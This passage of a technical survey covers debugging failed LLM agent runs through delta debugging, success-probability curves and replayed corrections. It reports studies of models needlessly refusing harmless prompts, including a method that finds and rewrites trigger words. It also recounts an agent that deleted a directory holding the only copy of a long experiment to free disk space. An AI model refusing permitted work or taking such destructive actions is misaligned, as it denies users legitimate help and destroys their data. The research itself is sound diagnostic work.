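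The remedy is to compare failed and successful runs within each variant, then combine the results. This works only for variants that have both failed and successful runs. If the original task always fails and the easier one always succeeds, the comparison can't separate the effect of an action from the effect of the change in the task.

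## Minimising prompts, contexts and recorded steps

Delta debugging needs a set of items to remove and a test that still works without them. In an agent system, the items can be the instructions in a prompt, the documents retrieved for a task, the messages a model received before one bad reply, or the steps of a whole run.

The first three are parts of the text of a single model call. A developer can delete some of that text, send the rest to the model again and check whether the bad reply returns, as in the eight-item museum example. Steps are much harder to delete because each one helped produce the steps after it.

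The same search can shorten a prompt that works. *SkillReducer* (2026) takes the description of when an agent should use a skill, splits it into clauses, and uses ddmin to find a small set that still lets the agent pick the right skill. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies ddmin to the worked examples in a prompt to study how the model uses them.

### Searching only the fragments a model cites

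A prompt can contain hundreds of paragraphs, and each test costs at least one model call. Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, a study from Amazon, therefore use the model's own reasoning to narrow the search:

1. A program puts a unique identifier around each sentence or paragraph of the input. It computes the identifier from the text itself.
2. The prompt tells the model to quote the fragments it relies on, with their identifiers. Recomputing an identifier from the quotation exposes any misquotation.
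3. A person or an automatic check labels the answer as right or wrong.
4. Delta debugging searches the cited fragments and ignores the rest.

In their example, a user asks whether an Amazon Lambda function must belong to the same account as the registry that stores its container image. The model answers "yes" because of an outdated sentence in the documentation. It cites five fragments, and the search isolates the outdated sentence.

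To test a subset of fragments, Zhu and colleagues write the beginning of the model's reply, listing only those fragments as references, and let the model finish the reasoning and the answer. They use this method, which they call binary partitioning, instead of simply deleting everything else. To allow for randomness, they repeat each test and count a subset as failing only if the number of wrong answers exceeds a threshold.

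When the correct answer is unknown, the method runs the same input at least ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. A fragment's suspiciousness score is the share of failed runs that cite it minus the share of successful runs that do. A strongly negative score points to information that the model tends not to use when it fails. The six formulas described earlier can't show this.

However, the majority answer can be wrong. In the paper's illustration of the scoring, the model answers the Lambda question "yes" seven times and "no" three times. The vote therefore labels "yes" as correct, although it is the outdated answer in the paper's other example. A developer following the scores would inspect the fragments that led to the right answer.

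### Results at Amazon

The table shows how far binary partitioning reduced two inputs.

| Case | Fragments in the input | Fragments cited | Fragments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented family tree with planted errors | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Contract audit | 502 | 21 | 3 |

The seven family-tree fragments were 1-minimal and included the planted errors, even though the questions didn't ask about those facts directly. In a second family-tree test, Zhu and colleagues made some definitions ambiguous and labelled ten runs by majority vote. The ambiguous definitions had the highest suspiciousness scores.

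The contract audit was a real system under development at Amazon. It compared contracts with data an analyst had typed in, and kept reporting that identical account numbers differed. After 28 test runs, the search left only one instruction, one piece of the contract and one piece of the data. The instruction was that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match", so the model treated a number with hyphens as different from the same number without them. Correcting the instruction fixed the error.

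The audit later gave inconsistent answers about how much a customer had committed to spend. Scoring ten runs pointed to an instruction that didn't specify whether an amendment overrides the main contract.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the results for both problems to a coding agent, Amazon Q Developer CLI, and asked it to repair the prompt. For the account numbers, the agent changed 36 of 29,516 tokens. For the spending commitments, it added a rule that amendments take precedence. The most common sequence of citations appeared in six of ten runs before this rule was added, while afterwards all ten runs had the same sequence and the correct answer. If the rule had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

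These are individual cases, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare the repairs with those the coding agent would make given only the full prompt and the wrong answer.

### Does the model cite what it used?

The search depends on the model reporting its sources accurately. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 11 models by changing the family-tree input and repeating each question ten times. The family was invented, so the answers couldn't have come from the models' training data.

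| Text given to the model | Correct answers, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Complete input | 72% to 100% |
| Only the cited fragments | 100% for every model |
| Everything except the cited fragments | 0% to 23% |
| Cited fragments and part of the rest | 78% to 100% |
| Nothing | 0% for every model |

The 23% came from Llama 4 Maverick, which sometimes found a longer route through the family tree. The other ten models were right at most 5% of the time without the cited fragments.

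This is good evidence that the models cited the facts they needed for a correct answer, but weaker evidence about debugging, which concerns wrong answers. A family-tree question depends on a few definite facts that are easy to cite, whereas a wrong answer may come from a vague instruction or the order of the documents. The search tests only the text the model cites, so it can't find a cause the model leaves out. All 11 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

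Writing the start of the reply adds another difficulty, because a reply that begins by citing an outdated rule is likely to follow it, whether or not the rule decided the original answer. Suppose the museum agent cites the web page but not the instruction to use the first total on any page. If a developer deletes everything except the page, the agent reads down to the right row, which shows that part of the cause is missing. If the developer instead keeps the whole input and changes only the citations, the agent gives the wrong answer again, and the page alone looks responsible even though the instruction is still in the input.

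A developer can check the final result by deleting or correcting those fragments in the complete input. The account-number error disappeared when developers corrected the instruction, so that result passed the check.

### Words that trigger needless refusals

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ddmin to find the words responsible. It removes whole sentences first, then splits the last remaining sentence into words. A small language model decides whether each reply is a refusal. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", only "kill" remains. Replacing it with "terminate" gets the user an answer.

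Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, on two benchmarks. Rewriting only the words that ddmin had found reduced needless refusals by an average of 69.19%. On XSTest, this targeted method's repair rate was 3.63% higher than that of rewriting the whole prompt. On OR-Bench, its repair rate was 11.92% lower, although it kept closer to the original meaning. The lower rate suggests that words outside the located fragment also contribute to some refusals.

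They also had a language model write new harmless prompts, each containing two of the fragments. The six models refused 56.5% of these on average, compared with 48.6% of the OR-Bench prompts the fragments came from. The fragments may not explain the whole increase, because the language model was also told to write prompts that looked sensitive.

Deleting words can change a prompt's meaning. One request in the study was for a misleading email to use in a security training exercise, and ddmin reduced it to "create misleading". This fragment omits the harmless purpose, so the model may refuse it for a different reason than it refused the full request. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe each result as one sufficient trigger, not the unique root cause, and note that a prompt may have several triggers.

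*SEDCoT* (2026) uses delta debugging to help a language model repair translated COBOL programs. To avoid overly specific fixes, it gives the model the full input in the first few rounds and the reduced input only in the last.

### The messages before one bad reply

A developer who already suspects a particular step can reduce the message history that led to it. In the museum run, the history before step 3 contains the query that omitted the year and the page that leads with the 2024 total. Reducing that history could show which of these made the subagent settle on the wrong number. Reducing the history before step 5 might explain the division by 52, but it wouldn't reveal that the total was already wrong, so this kind of search doesn't find the decisive error by itself.

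Removing old messages can also help for reasons unrelated to any particular mistake. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without the model's own earlier replies. In 34 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded only without them, and in five only with them. One model, Mistral-7B, tended to keep replying that it needed more information when its earlier replies were present. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing a model's earlier replies often made little difference to ordinary conversations and partly restored its performance on mathematics.

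If deleting one message fixes a reply, the developer should also try deleting other messages of similar length. If those deletions work equally well, the length of the history may be the problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a more selective system, Loci, which uses evidence of a failure to estimate which earlier interpretations of the conversation are invalid. Loci then weighs the effort of checking an interpretation against the risks of keeping or removing it.

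### Why deleting a step leaves a gap

Deleting a step from a trajectory may leave a record of events that could not have happened, whereas deleting a line from a web page leaves a shorter page that the browser can load.

Later steps may refer to a deleted step. Deleting step 2 of the museum run leaves a record in which the subagent settles on a total from a page it never opened. The environment may also depend on the step. If an agent edited a file at step 10 and ran the tests at step 15, deleting the edit makes the recorded test results wrong. Even a record without contradictions may be one the agent would never produce, such as one in which it fixes a bug without looking at any code. The model's reaction to such a record is weak evidence of what went wrong in the real run.

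Reducers for ordinary software deal with similar problems by using the structure of the input. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes several, including GReduce, which shortens the record of a test generator's choices instead of the test itself. The generator then builds a new test from the remaining choices. An agent could likewise continue from a changed history, but unlike a typical generator, it may act differently each time.

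The table shows what can happen after a developer deletes the search at step 2 of the museum run, or blanks its result.

| Treatment of the run | What happens | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the later steps as recorded | The subagent uses a page it never opened | How the model handles an inconsistent record |
| Delete the dependent steps too | Only the plan remains | Whether unrelated steps cause the failure |
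| Keep the search but blank its result | The subagent sees "no results" and may search again | The effect of losing the page, mixed with the effect of an empty result |
| Generate the later steps again | The team continues from the plan | The chance of failure without that search |
| Re-execute the other recorded actions without the model | The writer's recorded answer is still wrong | Whether those actions are enough to produce the failure |

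**Deleting dependent steps** requires knowing which steps they are. Strictly speaking, every later reply by the same agent depends on everything in its history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that recorded state alone isn't enough to identify which later events a change invalidates. A log that doesn't label each branch can combine events from incompatible runs and still look consistent.

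**Generating the later steps again** avoids these contradictions, but it makes the result depend on luck again. With the made-up chances given earlier, the museum team fails 60% of the time when it continues from the plan and 75% of the time when it continues from the faulty search. A single new continuation without the search will probably fail, and ddmin would then discard the search as irrelevant. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 150 continuations from each point.

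New continuations also leave ddmin without a fixed set of items. Once the team has searched again, the old steps 3 to 6 no longer exist, so the algorithm can't remove them. Shortening the run only from the end avoids this, because every prefix is a history that the agent produced.

**Re-executing recorded actions** works best when the failure lies in the environment, such as a set of broken files. It can be useless for a question-answering task. The writer's final message alone reproduces the museum team's wrong answer, so the search would keep that message and discard every earlier step that led to it.

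### Attempts to shorten whole runs

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply ddmin itself to whole failed agent trajectories, though two studies of coding agents come close.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) shortens successful runs. Coding agents often leave abandoned attempts in their final code. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines when only three were necessary. TRIM groups the agent's edits by attempt. It removes whole attempts where possible, then all the edits to a file, then single edits, running the tests after each removal. If it repeats each stage until nothing more can be removed, the remaining set of edits is 1-minimal.

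Mathai and colleagues' search made the agents' changes 17.9% to 32.9% shorter on a benchmark of Linux bugs, with roughly half as many test runs as delta debugging. A single pass without the 1-minimal guarantee gave the same result for 96.4% of trajectories. They can delete edits safely because they only need to rebuild the code, not work out what the agent would have done without an earlier edit. The same search could find the edits that break a test in a failed run, but not the reasoning behind them.

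*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shortens failed runs. A language model reads the trajectory and proposes a subset of steps to keep. A program re-executes the commands and file edits from those steps in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results are real. The agent then continues on its own, and the task's tests check its code. A subset counts only if exactly the same tests fail as in the original run.

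This worked for 78.9% of 298 failed runs, and the median run shrank from 129 steps to eight. In one run of 103 steps, 14 tests had failed. The model first selected eight steps and then 12, but each time only five of the 14 failures recurred. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14 failures.

The language model chooses the subsets, and nothing systematically tries removing each remaining step, so the method is not ddmin and its result may not be 1-minimal. Checking whether a set of eight steps is 1-minimal would take only eight more tests if the outcomes were reliable, so a developer could use the model's proposal as a starting point for ddmin.

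Successful runs shrank even more, from a median of 127 steps to four, probably because much of a coding run is reading and searching that doesn't change any files. A short failing run may still omit the original mistake. If an agent misreads a bug report at step 1 and makes a bad edit at step 40, re-executing the edit can reproduce the failure without the misreading, so the developer sees what broke the code but not why the agent did it.

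Wang and colleagues use the shortened runs to help another model improve a coding agent's prompts and tools. When they removed the shortening, the diagnosis of failures and the record of earlier fixes together, the share of test tasks solved fell from 38.0% to 35.8%. The standard errors were 2.1 and 1.4 points, and each figure comes from a single attempt at improving the agent, so the benefit of shortening the runs is uncertain.

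*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) replaces events with correct versions instead of deleting them, then reruns everything that depends on them. It looks for minimal sets of replacements that make the run succeed, which differs from finding a minimal set of steps that still fails. For example, if the museum planner always divides by 52, repairing the run takes two replacements, but re-executing the single recorded calculation is enough to reproduce the wrong number.

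## The chance of success from each point of a failed run

A developer can restore a failed run to its state after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. If half of the continuations after step 9 succeed but none after step 10 do, something at step 10 caused the failure. This method requires a reliable outcome check and an environment that the developer can restore, but it doesn't require successful runs for comparison or a list of elements to delete.

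The idea comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and similar systems generate many endings to a partial solution and count the correct ones. OmegaPRM finds the first wrong step by binary search, so it needs fewer endings. Shen and colleagues apply the idea to coding agents.

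### Prefix values and shares of responsibility

The prefix value, *V*, is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step with its remaining budget. Shen and colleagues measure the budget in steps, so an agent with a limit of 100 has 60 left after step 40. *V* starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and is zero after the last step of a failed run.

The drop at a step is *V* before the step minus *V* after it. Dividing the drop by *V* at the start of the run gives the step's share of the responsibility. The museum run, with its made-up chances, works out like this:

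| Step | *V* before | *V* after | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Search without the year | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| 3. Settle on the wrong total | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 4. Report the bare number | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| 5. Divide by 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 6. Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole run | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 100% |

The shares on a failed run always sum to 100%. Each step's *V* after is the next step's *V* before, so the values in between cancel when the drops are added. *V* ends at zero, so the total drop equals *V* at the start. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. Suppose the subagent had looked at the page again after step 3, raising *V* from 0.05 to 0.30, and had then reported the bare number anyway. The second look would have a share of −62.5% and the report a share of 75%, and the total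 would still be 100%.

The point of no return is the earliest step after which *V* stays close to zero. No number of failed continuations can prove that success is impossible, so Shen and colleagues require 95% confidence that *V* is at most 0.15. They can reach that confidence if all 24 of 24 continuations fail, but not if one succeeds. In the museum run, success is impossible only after step 4, but step 3 could already meet this standard because *V* is 0.05 there.

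### Restoring the run exactly

Continuations are informative only if they start from the state the agent was in at that point. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training runs, treats a prefix as complete only if it includes the model's recorded context and the matching files and running processes. If a developer restored only the messages, the agent would continue as though it had edited a file that was still unchanged.

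Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's software environment. After every command they compared the output, the return code and the changed files with the recording, ignoring timestamps, temporary paths and similar values. They dropped a run at the first mismatch. Of the 94 runs they tried, 70 (74%) matched the recording throughout. Most of the others printed values that could not be safely ignored, such as random tokens. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a deterministic environment and applies a stricter standard, under which every recorded observation must reappear byte for byte before the experiment continues.

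Replays from a saved state can match one another but differ from the original run, so comparing them only with one another can miss a problem with the saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a benchmark environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They restored five copies of each of 24 saved states. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that as well, all 24 matched the original.

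To estimate *V*, continuations from a replay only have to succeed as often as they would have from the original state, even if the replay isn't identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp treat this as a separate requirement with its own test. Shen and colleagues tested it at the start of five runs and found no significant difference between continuations and ordinary runs. But they had only eight of each per task, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

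### Curves for 47 failed coding runs

Shen and colleagues gave 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to a simple coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and ran each task eight times. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, 28 never, and 24 either once or seven times. All the curves come from failed runs of the remaining 21 tasks, which it solved two to six times.

The researchers left out the other tasks because their failures are hard to locate. When the agent almost never solves a task, *V* is near zero from the start and no step can lower it much. When the agent almost always solves it, most continuations of a failed run succeed unless they start late in the run. The method therefore has no large drop in *V* to find in the 28 tasks the agent never solved, although a developer may care about those most.

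To draw a curve, the researchers ran eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where *V* fell by at least 0.25 between neighbouring points, they tested the steps in between. They then added continuations around the largest drop and the likely point of no return. This took 331 continuations per curve on average, including 55 used only to test the judges. Small samples make a curve wobble, so the researchers fitted a line that never rose. They call the step at the line's largest drop the decisive step.

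A failure counts as a cliff if one drop in the chance of success accounts for at least half of the loss, and as erosion otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

One cliff came from a task about the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent confirmed the bug and read the code of the relevant class. At step 6 it searched for a different class, on the theory that the spacing must be handled there. Nine of the 32 continuations that started just before this search succeeded, but none of the 32 that started just after it did. The agent failed because it committed to the wrong theory. The search itself was harmless, and in a spectrum of tool calls it would look like any other file search.

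In one case of erosion, from the mathematics library SymPy, six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. The agent then formed a mistaken theory at step 7 and pursued it, and its chance of success fell gradually until the point of no return at step 28. The agent could have dropped the theory at many of the steps in between, so none of those steps is responsible for most of the failure.

The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to a file. The point of no return came a median of two steps after the largest drop in cliffs and 13 steps after it in erosion.

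### Judges' labels compared with the curves

The curves can be used to test judges without treating another reader's opinion as the correct answer. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to name the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. They took the instructions from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. A human with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 30 of the 47 runs, working from the same pages and without knowing the outcomes.

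| Where the answer fell | Four judges | Human | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 | 7 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 188 | 30 | 30 |

Only seven of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers also measured *V* directly before and after the labelled steps, with at least 16 continuations on each side. At 66% of the steps the judges named, success did not become less likely. The same was true of five of the human's ten tested labels and nine of Claude's 12, although these two readers were much more careful than the newest judges about successful runs. The human found a mistake in one of ten successful runs, and Claude found none.

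The true share of cases with no fall in the chance of success is probably below 66%, because with 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no fall about a third of the time. The judges were also told to find the first mistake, which may not be the one that lowered the chance of success most. In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A reader could reasonably call that a mistake, but the agent had already lost the task 11 steps earlier.

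A fairer score for gradual failures is the share of the total drop in the chance of success that happened within one step of the judge's answer. The two GPT-6 judges scored 16% and the human 14%. Always naming the agent's first file edit scored 7%, and naming a random step scored 4%. Shen and colleagues did not score any spectrum-based method this way, so whether suspiciousness scores would locate the drops more accurately is unknown.

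First-mistake labels can still help in choosing among finished runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their labels and used it to pick the best of several runs, which raised an agent's success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Restarting at the measured point

Knowing *V* also lets a developer compare continuing a run with starting over. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run with the remaining budget is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated how several restart rules would affect the success rate on the tasks they studied.

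| Rule | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 0.44 |
| Restart at the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| Restart at the largest drop | 0.56 |
| Restart at the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Restart at a judge's label | 0.36 to 0.41, depending on the judge |
| Always restart at step 10 | 0.37 |

Restarting based on judges' labels does worse than never restarting, because it happens too late in many failed runs and also interrupts successful ones. But the comparison favours the measured points because the researchers, who had curves only for failed runs, assumed that a rule based on *V* would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed.

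They also tried real restarts on the 30 of the 47 runs that had a restart point, with eight fresh runs for each. These succeeded 39% of the time overall, compared with 26% for continuing. Thirteen of the restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so their apparent advantage must have been chance. The fresh runs confirm this, since those from step 0 succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. Fresh runs from the other 17 points succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing.

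The gain suggests that *V* contains useful information, but measuring *V* does not save computation, because a developer who can run hundreds of continuations could simply attempt the task again several times. Predicting the outcome from the log would take less computation, but Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found that this barely works early in a run. In their study of 147,002 coding-agent runs, models that read the first 20,000 tokens of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task picked the successful one about half the time, no better than guessing. In 216 of the 224 settings tested, letting every run continue solved more tasks, at lower cost, than restarting.

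### Failures without a clear onset

In some failed runs, there is no point at which the agent's chance of success drops. *Before the Fall*, a study on the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference website, used small local models on 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, email and inventory. It compares the chance of failure when continuing from the run's opening steps (a prefix) with the chance from the start, and looks for a minimal failing prefix, the shortest one that makes failure clearly more likely. This prefix is minimal only in where it ends, so unlike a 1-minimal set, it can contain many irrelevant steps.

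| Failed runs | Onset located | Failing from the start | Unstable under replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 runs with planted faults | 7 | 20 | 23 |

The second row is more surprising because replay located an onset in only seven of the 50 runs, even though the researchers had altered the evidence, memory or tool inputs in all of them. A planted fault produces no onset if the agent would have failed anyway or usually recovers from the fault. The samples are small, but these results are a reason to let a replay method return "no clear onset" instead of requiring it to select a step.

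In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide failed attempts at mathematics problems in a similar way. In the largest group, the model had almost no chance from the start. In the next largest, it lost its chance partway through. In the rest, a new continuation could still have succeeded from the last point tested. To allow for recoveries, they count an attempt as lost only from the point after which *V* never again rises above 0.1. That point typically came 70% to 75% of the way through, compared with about halfway for the point of no return in Shen and colleagues' coding runs.

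### When *V* and the mistake come apart

A wrong step lowers *V* only if it is worse than what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose the museum subagent leaves out the year in half of its searches, and the team succeeds 55% of the time when it includes the year and 25% when it doesn't. Before the search, *V* is the average of the two, 0.40, so leaving out the year lowers it by 0.15. If the subagent left out the year 90% of the time, *V* before the search would be only 0.28, and the same mistake would lower it by 0.03. The mistake's share of the responsibility would fall from 37.5% to 11%, although fixing it would help more runs. A mistake that the agent makes every time doesn't lower *V*. Suspiciousness scores have the same problem with an action that occurs in every run.

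Agents can also recover from harmful steps. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 30.5% of the runs with a mistake still solved the task. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each tool call could be carried out when the agent made it. One GPT-5.4 agent completed 94% of its tasks, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls, so at least half of its successful runs included one. *V* can rise again after a harmful step. Because Shen and colleagues' fitted line can't rise, it flattened what appear to be real recoveries in two of their 47 curves.

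*V* also depends on which agent continues the run. A stronger model might recover from a prefix where a weaker one would fail. *SCAN* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a correct step can look wrong because the model that continues from it makes mistakes. This dependence is acceptable for a developer who wants to improve one agent, but labels based on that agent's *V* may not suit another.

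The step budget also affects where the largest drop in the chance of success appears. An agent that has used 90 of its 100 steps may fail only because it runs out of steps, and 31% of all continuations in the study ended that way. When the researchers gave the agent the full 100 steps again at every point in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved later in four of them, twice to the last step. With a weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, the drop moved later in all ten.

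The estimates are also imprecise, even with hundreds of continuations per run. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating a small set of continuations could give a different count. In Shen and colleagues' study, both sides of the largest drop had at least 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. When they simulated repeating the whole procedure, it found the same step 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. It found the same step 39% of the time for cliffs and 22% for erosion.

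The point of no return is easier to establish, and the researchers found one in every run. But in four runs the largest drop comes after it. In one of these, on a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, *V* should have been below 0.15 from step 76 onward, but the fitted line falls by about 0.2 at step 98, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

Finally, *V* depends on the outcome check. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run passed the outcome check. If it had been replayed from before and after the deletion, *V* would probably have been higher after it, because the agent needed the space to finish.

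## Replacing steps and rerunning

Continuing a failed run from different points shows where the agent's chance of success fell, but not what it should have done instead. To test a specific correction, a developer restores the run to just before the suspected step, substitutes the corrected step, lets the agent continue and applies the outcome check. In the museum run, the developer could replace the search at step 2 with one that includes the year. This test is close to the definition of a decisive error, except that the agent actually generates the later steps, so they can go wrong again.

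### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automate this test for teams of agents led by an orchestrator. Such a team often tries one plan, gives up and makes another, so a single run can contain several attempts with different mistakes. When they reviewed 29 failed runs from Who&When, they doubted the labelled step in 14 of them, and nine of those 14 contained more than one attempt. Their system therefore handles each attempt separately:

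1. A language model splits the log wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, which changes either the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent.
4. The system restores the saved state before that step, applies the correction and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

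A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. If fewer succeed but the team carried out the correction in at least two replays, the diagnosis is partly validated if the team got clearly closer to the solution and refuted if it did not. All other diagnoses are inconclusive, usually because the team didn't carry out the correction.

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
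|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. When instructed to open the file, the agent did so, but the team still failed because the agent had already opened the same file in the original run. In one inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system solved three previously inconclusive tasks.

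Two methods that criticise and revise the answer at the end of a run fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from the Who&When set. But neither method reran the agents from the middle of the run, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the successful replays would have succeeded without a correction.

### Three corrections for every step

*CausalFlow* tests every step of a failed run except the last, without first diagnosing the failure. A language model proposes three small corrections for each of these steps, and a step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

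| Tasks | Failures repaired | How the researchers determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 173 of 330 | A language model predicted it |
| Short programs | 201 of 488 | They ran the program's tests |
| Hard web questions | 32 of 146 | A language model predicted and graded it |
| Medical web questions | 149 of 335 | A language model predicted and graded it |

The agent therefore never continued from the corrected step in 354 of the 555 repairs. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each set of web questions by hand. Excluding unclear cases, 91% of the checked repairs were genuine for the hard questions and 86% for the medical questions.

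The input to the model that writes the corrections includes the right answer to the task and an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of corrections that succeeded fell from 63% to 41% on the hard web questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but rose from 54% to 61% on the programs, where the tests give a definite result.

Counting a step as responsible after a single success also makes it easy to blame a harmless step by chance. Suppose an agent that continues from any step in a run succeeds 20% of the time, whatever is changed. Three useless corrections to a harmless step would then produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In a run of ten harmless steps, about five would look responsible on average.

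### Repair or a lucky rerun

The most serious objection to all these tests is that a rerun may succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. If successful runs fail this often when repeated, some failed runs will succeed without any repair.

SymTrace tests a correction to one step while keeping everything before it unchanged. It records every request to a model or tool, along with the response. To replay a run, it restarts the team of agents and returns the recorded responses, checking that each new request matches the recorded one. At the chosen step it applies the correction, and from there the models and tools respond live. When no correction was applied, replays reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns.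 The improvement was limited because 71% of the replays had only two or three recorded events before the chosen step. With at least nine, the advantage over a complete rerun was about 26 percentage points.

They then tried six ways of rescuing 536 failed runs:

| Method | Tries | Runs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice | 1 | 20.15% |
| Rerun from the beginning, without advice | 3 | 6.90% |
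| Rerun after the agent reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The advice depends on the symptom. For example, an agent that keeps repeating itself is told to choose an action that makes progress. With the same number of tries, this method rescued more than five times as many runs as replaying from a random step, so luck can't account for most of its success. However, the replays from random steps included no advice about a symptom, so the gain could come from choosing the right step, from the advice, or from both. Luan and colleagues don't claim to separate these effects. Giving the same advice at a random step would help separate them.

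A rerun can produce an accepted answer without repairing the failure. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, and the team couldn't extract the weather data from the web pages. In a rerun without advice, the team gave the correct answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general historical patterns. In the two reruns with feedback, the team still lacked the data and said it couldn't determine the answer, so both failed the outcome check.

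### What to compare a rescue with

Suppose, as before, that the museum team succeeds 55% of the time if the search at step 2 includes the year and 25% of the time if it doesn't, and that the subagent includes the year in half of its searches. A developer adds the missing year to the search in a failed run and finds that 55% of the continuations succeed. The correction doesn't account for all 55 points, because some continuations would have succeeded without it.

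One possible control repeats the faulty search and lets the team continue. This succeeds 25% of the time, so the better search raises the success rate by 30 points. Another control lets the subagent choose its search again. This succeeds 40% of the time, so the correction adds 15 points to what a retry from the same step achieves. Either control has to start at the step the developer corrected, because the chance of a lucky success depends on how much of the run can still change. In the museum run, that chance is 40% when the team starts again from the plan and zero after the subagent has reported the bare number.

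*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the second kind of replay to find the responsible step. The method keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the same model choose the step again, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times. The success rate of these runs is the prefix value just before that step. But replacing an early step also regenerates everything after it, so even the harmless plan in the museum run would appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the *latest* step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference, called the point of commitment.

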